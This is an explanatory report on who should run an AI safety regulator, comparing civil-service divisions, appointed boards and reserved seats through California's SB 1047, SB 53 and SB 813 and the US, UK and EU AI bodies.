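# Who should run an AI safety regulator: civil-service divisions, appointed boards, and reserved seats for industry and open-source developers

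## What an AI safety regulator does and who can be put in charge

An AI safety regulator is a public body that oversees the developers of the most capable AI systems to prevent severe harms, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or a system escaping its developer's control. Lawmakers usually limit its reach to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which they identify by the computing power or money used to train them or by the developer's revenue.

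In September 2025, California enacted the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Congress had passed no equivalent by December 2026, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas might make it into a final law.

Anyone drafting such a law has to choose who makes the regulator's decisions. The law can give this job to career officials in a government department, a board of political appointees, or a board with some seats reserved for groups with a stake in the outcome, such as AI companies or developers who release their models openly.

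### The decisions

Every other duty depends on which models the law covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. SB 53, the narrower law that followed a year later, keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies its heavier requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

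Developers face a penalty for breaking a binding rule but may face none for departing from guidance. SB 1047 legally required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but it only required them to "consider" guidance from federal standards bodies and the state agency. Even so, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care might well ask whether it had followed the published guidance.

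Many recent proposals rely on outside auditors, so somebody has to decide who may audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a California bill whose June 2026 version gave this job to a new seven-member commission. The commission would have written the procedures for suspending or removing auditors, on grounds including misstatements in audit reports and conflicts of interest. This power matters because the developer usually hires the auditor, and has an incentive to keep hiring a lax one if no public body can remove it.

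Developers also have to report dangerous incidents. SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General. Under SB 53 they have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An official then has to decide whether to file the report, question the developer, warn other companies, or pass the report to someone who can sue.

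A regulator's most serious decisions are whether to seek a penalty and whether to block a model. SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million floor for training compute, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

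The federal proposals for blocking a model differ mostly over who decides. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use by emergency order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under a draft bill circulated by the AI company Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

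Where no regulator holds these powers, companies make many of the same decisions themselves. Six large AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January 2027.

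### Moving a threshold

The compute threshold shows why both experts and elected officials claim these decisions. SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to revise the figure of 10^26 by January 2027 and every year after, and no revision could take effect without a board's approval. The new figure had to reflect the scientific literature and cover models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

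Suppose training methods improve, and government testers find that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now gives an attacker as much help as one trained with 10^26 did a year earlier (these numbers are invented). This is a technical finding, so another laboratory can repeat the tests, and a legislator with no background in the field has little to add.

Suppose the testers estimate that any one such model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a critical harm, and that forty models lie between the old threshold and the proposed one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − 0.9999^40, or about 0.4 percent.

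Whether the state should lower the line depends on whether a 0.4 percent yearly chance of disaster is tolerable, what the developers of those forty models would spend on compliance, and whether some of them would stop releasing their work, so test results are not enough to decide it. Elected officials claim this judgement because voters can remove them for getting it wrong, and testers' skill gives them no special authority over it.

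In practice, estimating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable are hard to separate. There is no long record of AI catastrophes to draw on, so the 1 in 10,000 figure rests on assumptions, and a cautious tester will choose different ones from a confident tester. The estimate a politician receives therefore already includes some of the judgement about acceptable risk, and the politician may be unable to tell whether the estimate is sound.

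California's lawmakers have repeatedly changed who makes this decision. SB 1047 gave it jointly to an agency and a board. Early drafts of SB 53 gave it to the Attorney General. Under the final law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Department of Technology recommends changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* lists the removal of the Attorney General's power among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

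Even in SB 1047, the California Legislature kept part of the decision for itself. The agency and the board could change the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost test stayed in the statute and rose only with inflation. In the invented case above, lowering the compute threshold would have covered none of the forty models if each had cost less than that to train. The original definition also stayed in force if the agency adopted no regulation in time, so a board that could not agree on the first revision would have left the threshold at 10^26.

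Audit standards raise the same difficulty. The June version of SB 813 required the commission to write criteria for whether a system keeps its risk at an "appropriate" level, given its purpose, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of harm. An engineer can estimate the likelihood of harm, but deciding what level of risk is appropriate takes more than engineering expertise.

### Three ways to run the regulator

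A civil-service division is a unit of a government department in which career officials work under an official or a single appointee, with no board above them. To change a threshold, the staff study the evidence and write a recommendation, which the head of the unit or a minister signs. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office are all organized roughly this way, though their powers differ widely.

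A governing board is a group of appointed members who must approve the regulator's decisions by vote before they take effect. Staff still do the technical work and bring a proposed threshold to the board, which can approve it, reject it or send it back.

On a board with reserved seats the procedure is the same, but the law sets aside places for named groups. One of the people voting on the forty models might then come from a company that trains such models, or from the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. (People often call these models "open source", loosely.)

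It matters a great deal whether a body governs or advises. An advisory body gives opinions that the regulator may reject. A body's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, since "board", "council" and "commission" can each describe either. A more reliable test is whether the regulator can go ahead when the members object.

A board can have expert seats, which go to people for their knowledge of a subject, and reserved seats, which go to members of an affected group. SB 1047 had both kinds, with one seat for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another for "a member of the open-source community". The commission in the June version of SB 813 had a seat for an academic with experience of AI safety research, and one each for businesses with more than 100 workers, businesses with fewer, civil society, and workers.

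The last difference is how members can be dismissed. When a member serves at pleasure, the appointing authority (the person or body that chose the member, such as a governor or a legislative committee) may dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. For-cause protection allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty.

A fixed term sets when an appointment ends but does not by itself rule out earlier dismissal. SB 1047's board members would have served at the pleasure of the appointing authority, for no more than eight consecutive years. That authority could therefore have dismissed any member, including one whose seat the law reserved for a particular group.

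### Four meanings of accountability

Nearly everyone in this debate wants the regulator to be accountable, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that it should answer to elected officials, who choose its head, set its budget, question it at hearings and can often dismiss its leaders. Others mean that it should answer to the courts, where a judge can review whether it followed the law and had evidence for what it did. Anthropic's draft would require that review before the regulator could block a model, whereas more commonly a company sues after the regulator has acted.

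A regulator can also answer to the public by publishing its reasons, so that outsiders can dispute them. Confidentiality limits how much outsiders can check. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, but it would have exempted the copies they gave the Attorney General from California's public records law. Outsiders could have read the regulator's conclusions without seeing all the information behind them.

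Finally, a regulator can answer to the groups its decisions affect by consulting them or giving them a vote. The version of SB 813 that became law in September 2026 uses working groups to gather stakeholders' views, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

Making an agency more accountable to one group can make it less accountable to another, so a claim that it is "more accountable" needs to specify to whom. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Such an arrangement brings the center closer to one set of elected officials but leaves the public, and possibly Congress, with less information about its work.

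### Capture and token inclusion

Regulatory capture is a regulator's lasting tendency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A single ruling that pleases a company doesn't establish capture, because the ruling may be correct. A regulator can be captured even if industry has no seats on its board. Officials may depend on developers for information, access to models or their next jobs, and political superiors may pressure them. CAISSI has no industry board members, yet some critics told ABC News they feared its findings could be softened in deference to the tech industry.

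Token inclusion means giving a group a seat or a hearing but no chance of changing the decision. A member can attend every meeting and still be a token if others make the decision elsewhere, or if the meeting papers arrive too late to read.

The usual remedies for tokenism and capture conflict. Giving an affected group more votes makes its presence less of a token, but when the group is the regulated industry, more votes also make capture easier. A board can have both problems at once, for example when its company representative can call on a large technical staff and its open-source member prepares alone in the evenings.

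### AI bodies and proposals in December 2026

In the United States, most of the stronger powers exist only in bills. President Trump's June 2026 executive order expressly rules out reading its testing framework as authority for mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISI has had no permanent director since the summer. Its acting head is Arvind Raman, who runs its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The new federal Super Intelligence Force, under director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, is to coordinate government work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

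At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a cabinet-level department and require developers to get its approval before deploying certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

| Body | Where it sits | Who heads it | Governing board? | Can it bind developers? |
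|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department, within NIST | NIST's director, acting | No | No; testing is voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | A director | No | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | A director | No; a board of member states advises | Yes, through the Commission's orders and fines |
| SB 53 offices | California's Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General and Department of Technology | Each office's own head | No | Yes; the Attorney General can sue |
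| SB 813 framework, in effect from January 2027 | California's Government Operations Agency | The agency's secretary | No; working groups | No; voluntary |
| Commission in SB 813's June 2026 version, never created | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Seven members, five of them the governor's choices | Yes, with reserved seats | Little; no liability solely for missing a standard |
| Board of Frontier Models in SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Government Operations Agency | An executive officer of the governor's choosing | Yes, nine members, some in reserved seats | Yes; regulations needed its approval |
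| Emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill | US Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | No | Yes, by emergency order |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill, pending | New cabinet-level department | A cabinet secretary | No | Yes, by approving models before deployment |

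## California's 2024 bill: from a civil-service division to a nine-member board

California's lawmakers proposed three kinds of regulator in successive versions of SB 1047 within seven months. The bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024, made a division of career officials the regulator. By July, the bill placed that division under a five-member board. By the end of August, lawmakers had removed the division and required a nine-member board to approve rules written by an existing state agency. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill, the last dated September 3.

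### February: a division inside the Department of Technology

The February 7 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) placed a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, which looks after the state government's own computer systems. The department's director is the state's chief information officer, who advises the governor on information technology and enforces technical standards across state departments, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024).

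The bill put no board above the division. It also named no head and set no qualifications for the staff, which left the department to decide what kind of people to hire.

The division's staff would have read developers' annual safety certifications and published a summary, published anonymized incident reports, accredited outside auditors for three years at a time, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. They would also have hosted confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits over AI injuries, and appointed advisory committees on emergencies and on open-source AI. The division could have charged fees to cover its costs, but it could have spent the money only after the Legislature appropriated it.

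A developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from the division. Officials could in effect have created new obligations for developers by publishing a document, without a vote by anyone outside the department.

But they could not change which models the law covered. The bill itself set the threshold of 10^26 operations and a second test that covered models with similar performance on common benchmarks. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill on April 2, asked who would choose the benchmarks. A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The coalition wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, finished its work on standards.

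Despite these complaints, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, according to Tech Policy Press. The proposed regulator was still a division of the Department of Technology at that point, so at most one senator voted no because of doubts about the regulator.

### June and July: five members above the division

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which heard the bill on June 18, proposed the board along with two new powers for the division. From 2027 the division would revise the compute thresholds by regulation, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division. The committee reasoned that the division would then decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. It wanted a board to "supervise and direct" the division so that the public could see and take part in these decisions.

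The committee reserved one seat each for academia, industry and the open-source community, hoping a mix of perspectives would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias". It also moved the division from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.

Legislators were content to leave the regulator to career officials while the bill itself fixed the threshold. They added political appointees when they gave the officials power to decide who was covered, which may help explain why legislators want boards.

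The committee expected the regulator to use that power to lower the threshold as well as raise it. The threshold should fall if a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause mass casualties. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless in five years' time, and because checking all of them could overwhelm the division, raising the threshold would have let it control its workload.

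A second threshold, for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), was harder to set. Under the June text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became legally responsible for the result. Below that figure, the original developer remained responsible, even though the other company's training could use almost a third of the 10^26 operations that made a model subject to the law.

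The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. Leaked figures, which the committee said might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). According to OpenAI's documentation, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, that is one 65-millionth of GPT-4's original training text. Setting this threshold takes technical skill, but it also divides legal responsibility between the companies that release models and the people who adapt them.

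The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the bill's next printed version to last for any length of time. The Governor would appoint the board members from academia, industry and the open-source community, each subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one member without restriction.

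None of the five members had to know anything about AI safety. A professor of any subject could have filled the academic seat. The text also set no term lengths, no procedure for dismissing members, and no rule on whether they could own shares in an AI company.

However, this board had authority over staff. The division was under its "direct supervision", so its members could presumably have told officials what to work on as well as objected to the results.

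The division had meanwhile lost some of its power. Developers now only had to "consider" its guidance, and the July text replaced the accreditation of auditors with guidance on how to conduct an audit. Fifteen days after the hearing, half of the committee's reason for creating a board was gone, but the board remained because the division still controlled the thresholds. Wiener had already promised the committee that he would specify the board's structure and responsibilities in more detail.

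### August: nine members and no division

Wiener announced the next set of changes on August 15. The bill's next printed text is dated August 19, and the Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the division was dropped because stakeholders "worried about excessive institutional overhead". This is a supporter's account of a concession, since Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors.

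The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that some people believed the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. The explanations are compatible, since removing a new government office is an easy way to reassure legislators who dislike its cost.

It is less clear how much overhead the change would have saved. Calvin listed three duties that moved to the Government Operations Agency, which were revising the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance, and writing regulations for auditors. The Agency would still have needed staff who could do that work, and the board above them grew from five members to nine. Most of the saving would have come from dropping the division's other duties.

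Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) noted that enforcement would continue through the Attorney General's office. Earlier versions of the bill gave the Attorney General a technical office to advise on possible violations, but the final bill gave that job to nobody. Incident reports and statements of compliance would have gone straight to the Attorney General, whose lawyers would have had to find their own experts to interpret them. The final bill also did not require publication of anonymized incident reports, and it included no developer fees to fund the regulator.

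The final text, which the California Legislature sent to the Governor in September, distributed the seats as follows.

| Type of member | Five-member board, July 3 text | Nine-member board, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the open-source community | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Member of the AI industry | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation |
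| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in AI safety | None | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | None | One; Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Academic | One, in any field; Governor, with Senate confirmation | Two, with expertise in AI; Speaker of the Assembly |
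| Member with no stated qualification | Two; one chosen by the Speaker, one by the Senate Rules Committee | Two; Senate Rules Committee |

In July, three of the board's five members came from named groups, and no seat required technical knowledge of AI. The final text expanded the board to nine seats, five of them for experts. The industry and open-source members kept their seats, but each now had one of nine votes instead of one of five.

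The final text also added rules for board members. A member had to be free of "direct and indirect external influence" and could not seek or take instructions from anyone. Members could not do other work, paid or unpaid, that was incompatible with their duties. They also could not hold a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, at appointment or during their term. This condition is hard to reconcile with a seat for a member of the AI industry. SB 1047 itself set no waiting period for members who left the board to work for a developer.

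All nine members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for up to eight years, which weakened the rule on outside influence. The Speaker could not lawfully have told an appointee how to vote, but could have dismissed that appointee the day after the vote. Appointees who wanted to stay would have had an incentive to vote as they thought the Speaker preferred.

The Governor could also appoint an executive officer, subject to Senate confirmation and removable at will. This officer was the board's administrative head and had a broad duty to ensure that the board met its responsibilities. The July text contained the same provision, but the board then had a division to supervise. Under the final text, the board had no division, and the staff who drafted the rules worked for the Agency.

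### One rule from draft to lawsuit

Suppose the Agency's staff wanted to bar auditors from examining any developer that had paid them for other work in the past two years. The final version of SB 1047 would have required the Agency to issue binding audit regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after, so the staff would have had a reason to draft the rule and a deadline for it.

They must first consider existing audit standards and the views of academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community. Their draft must also be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, though the Agency can ask for more than that guidance does.

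The Agency then sends the regulation to the board, because no regulation or guidance under this part of the bill could take effect without the board's approval. The bill gave the members no power to change the two-year period. If they think it is too long and would accept one year, they can refuse the rule and explain why, and the Agency can decide whether to come back with a shorter period.

If the board approves the rule and an auditor deliberately breaks it, the Attorney General may sue for civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. The board has no part in enforcement and cannot open an investigation, hear evidence, set the penalty, settle the case or make the Attorney General act.

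If the board had refused to approve the audit rules, audits would have continued under the bill's more general wording, which required developers, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor who followed "best practices". Refusal would therefore have helped members who wanted weaker audit rules more than members who wanted stronger ones. For example, voting down a two-year period would have left the looser standard in place, with no fixed period at all. That would have suited a member who thought two years was too long, but one who thought it was too short would have gained nothing.

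Refusing the Agency's change to the compute threshold would have kept more models outside the law if the Agency wanted to lower the threshold, and more models inside it if the Agency wanted to raise the threshold.

Calvin wrote that the board would "oversee the work" of the Agency on this bill, which overstates the final board's power somewhat. The board in the July version supervised a staff, whereas the final board could block the Agency's rules and guidance but could not require it to write any. The bill also set no quorum and no deadline for filling seats, so a Governor who disliked the coming rules might have delayed them by leaving some of the five seats he controlled empty.

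### The dispute over expertise and political control

The February division might have lacked expertise. Running a state's computer systems is poor preparation for judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the bill did not require anyone in the division to know how to make that judgment.

Still, the bill did not stop the department from hiring such people, and the division could have charged fees to pay for them. It could also have relied on accredited auditors for some of the detailed work. Whether it recruited good staff would have depended on salaries and appropriations that the bill did not set.

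The final text only partly addressed this worry. It required expertise on the board, which voted on rules, but set no qualifications for the Agency staff who wrote them. A weapons expert on the board could have spotted a bad rule but could not have made up for one the Agency never drafted. The expert also had no formal role when the Attorney General decided whether an incident report showed a violation.

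Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected to the five-member board on different grounds, calling it "governance by politicians rather than governance by scientists". It argued that because the Legislature either appointed each member directly or confirmed them through the Senate, any person or party that controlled the Legislature would control the regulator and, indirectly, California's whole AI industry. It also criticized the lack of term limits for members.

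Context Fund was right that two of the five members were legislative appointees and the other three needed the Senate's consent. But consent gave the Senate less than full control, because if it rejected the Governor's nominee for the industry seat, the Governor would choose the next one. The Governor also picked a majority of the members and could dismiss the executive officer, and so would have been more likely than the Speaker to dominate the board.

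Splitting the appointments between the Governor and the Senate matters less when one party holds both branches, as the Democrats did in California in 2024. If the Governor and the Senate majority agree on AI policy, they can fill the board with people who share their view, and the split offers little protection.

The regulator would have had considerable influence over a few large developers and much less over everyone else, so the claim about controlling the whole industry was overstated. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, developers only had to consider the regulator's guidance, and penalties required a lawsuit.

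The August amendments addressed some of these complaints. Five seats now required expertise, which would have given scientists and security specialists a majority if the Governor and the Speaker filled them as intended. The eight-year limit addressed the complaint about terms. Calvin also pointed to a concession for people who adapt open models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties as a developer, and no agency could have changed that figure. The Legislature settled this question, which mattered greatly to open-source developers, in the bill itself rather than leaving it to a board on which they had one seat.

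Political control hardly changed between the July and September texts. All nine members still needed the Legislature's appointment or consent, and the share it appointed directly rose from 40 percent (two of five) to 44 percent (four of nine). The September text made the politicians' control explicit by having members serve at pleasure, whereas the July text had no rule on dismissal. However, the politicians would have had to choose more of their appointees from among experts.

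### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so the Board of Frontier Models was never formed. His veto message mentioned the board when describing the bill, but his objections concerned which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous.

The board could not have fixed that problem, because neither it nor the Agency could change the $100 million cost test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out in June that the Legislature might have to change the test if models above the compute threshold became cheaper to train and proved dangerous.

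## Regulators run as civil-service divisions

The first draft of SB 1047 put a division of career officials in charge, and most existing AI bodies work roughly that way. Career officials usually get their jobs on merit, through open competition, and keep them when the government changes. The United States adopted this principle for part of its federal workforce in the Pendleton Act of 1883, after decades in which winning parties rewarded their supporters with government posts.

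Civil-service divisions pay staff according to a scale, which limits a manager's freedom to pay an exceptional engineer more than the grade allows. The main US federal scale has 15 grades with ten steps in each.

After a probation period of a year or two, a US career official can generally lose the job only for misconduct or poor performance, or because the post is eliminated, and can appeal. Protection is much weaker during probation, which matters for a new regulator because nearly everyone there is a new hire. The Trump administration has also moved to remove this protection from about 50,000 officials whose work influences policy, and that group could plausibly include officials who set thresholds for AI models.

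The legal power to decide usually belongs to the minister or department head, and officials use it on that person's behalf. British courts have accepted since *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* in 1943 that an official's decision counts as the minister's own. In the United States, a statute typically gives the power to a department's Secretary, who delegates it in writing and can usually take it back.

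Suppose a division's testers find that a new model can break into a bank's network. A team leader checks their method, and the head of the division signs the report. Lawyers then look for trade secrets, security officials decide whether the details would help criminals, and the minister's office asks for time to prepare a response. Each has a legitimate reason to hold the report, but together they could delay its publication for months, even if nobody changes the findings. Job protection helps the testers write an honest report, but it doesn't give them the power to publish it.

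### The arguments about career officials

Testing AI systems takes skill that people build over years. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. A tester now has to read every step the agent took, because it may have booked the right flight but made a serious mistake along the way.

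Continuity is therefore a good reason to want career officials, though they provide less of it than the theory predicts. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) examined federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's.

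Government staff can also see information that outsiders can't. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory reviews of powerful models, argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk.

A division also makes it clear who is responsible. If it ignores a warning and people die, legislators can question its head and the minister, whereas each member of a nine-person board can say that the others outvoted them.

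Career officials answer to a politician who can overrule them, which weakens the objection that they are too far from voters. Critics argue that a resident who thinks the threshold is too low cannot vote out the official who recommended it. She can vote against the government, but the election will probably be decided by taxes and health care. Recent American experience suggests the opposite problem, in which politicians control a technical unit so closely that its expertise stops mattering.

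The other objections are harder to answer. Governments pay far less than AI companies and often depend on them for information and recruits. The three best-known AI bodies of this type handle these problems differently.

| Question | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads it? | An acting director who also runs NIST | Two directors | A director, under one of the European Commission's directors-general |
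| Who can dismiss the head? | The Commerce Department; in practice, the White House | The department that employs them | The Commission |
| How many staff? | Less than a third of the UK institute's total | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not technical |
| What is the top or typical pay? | Up to $195,200 in 2025 on the main federal scale | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff in 2025 | From about €4,000 a month for specialists on contracts |
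| What is the budget? | $10 million a year, plus a loan | About £66 million a year before a recent increase | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Who controls publication? | The White House stopped most reports in June 2026 | The institute, subject to ministers | The Commission |

### The American center

CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026. It is to be industry's "primary point of contact" for government testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign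 governments, so the same unit has to look for dangers in a company's product and help that company abroad.

The center received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That annual amount would pay for 50 people at a full cost of $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's figure at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million federal technology loan.

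The center has still attracted good people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment (making models do what their developers intend). Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

Its leaders have not stayed long. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. The Associated Press says he was fired, while other accounts say officials asked him to resign. The White House acted after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account that MeriTalk cites. Anthropic, where Burns had gained some of the experience that qualified him for the job, was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

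Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced him and resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. The center's acting director already has a full-time job running NIST. That weakens the case that a division gives legislators one clearly responsible official, because this official must also answer for a much larger institute.

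The White House also controls what the center publishes. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop releasing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A month earlier, White House officials had made the center take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

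The halt has had at least one exception. NIST later listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. One assessment isn't enough to show that officials are making exceptions mainly for Chinese models, but if they are, Americans can read their government's findings about foreign models but not about the ones they are most likely to use.

The center's reporting line has also changed. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, to help manage the center, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

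There is a reasonable argument for the move. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Straight Arrow News. The center had apparently tested a model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations seemed to have little influence, because the real dispute was among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Testers who worked closer to those people might have had more say. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

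Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that being close to President Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", but its annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

The critics have the stronger case for now. Cairncross helped stop the center's public reports, and under the October plan some of its most senior staff answer to him. If they gain influence over the President's decisions, outsiders will have trouble finding out whether those decisions followed the evidence. The informal reporting line adds to the problem because Congress has no written order to examine. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside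 consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Congress could make the center harder to sideline by passing H.R. 9363, a bipartisan House bill that would write the center into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that sum, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure, but Transformer also reports that a House rule limited the bill to $20 million.

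A permanent legal basis would make the center difficult to abolish and might help it recruit. It would have protected Burns's job only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissing a director. Requiring companies to hand over models would take a separate power, such as those several pending bills propose.

Some lawmakers would go further and move the center to the Department of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. But the center would then be subject to another department's priorities, and a military department would probably publish even less.

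### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISSI does. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute "binding regulatory functions", Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government by describing the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

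The institute does have far more money than CAISSI. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it got £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that spending is about $86 million a year, almost nine times CAISSI's regular budget and almost six times its budget with the loan included. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026.

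The money seems to have produced results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American center found. The evidence is imperfect because developers choose what to list and the center may have reported problems privately. But it suggests that companies will give a capable tester useful access even when no law requires it.

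Companies have their own reasons to support a well-funded institute that can find flaws but cannot issue fines, because it gives developers expert testing at public expense. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the new money as something the trade association had requested on behalf of the technology industry. The public also benefits from the testing, so industry's support is not evidence of capture. A harder test of the institute's independence would be whether it published a finding that a company strongly opposed, because that company could refuse to share its next model.

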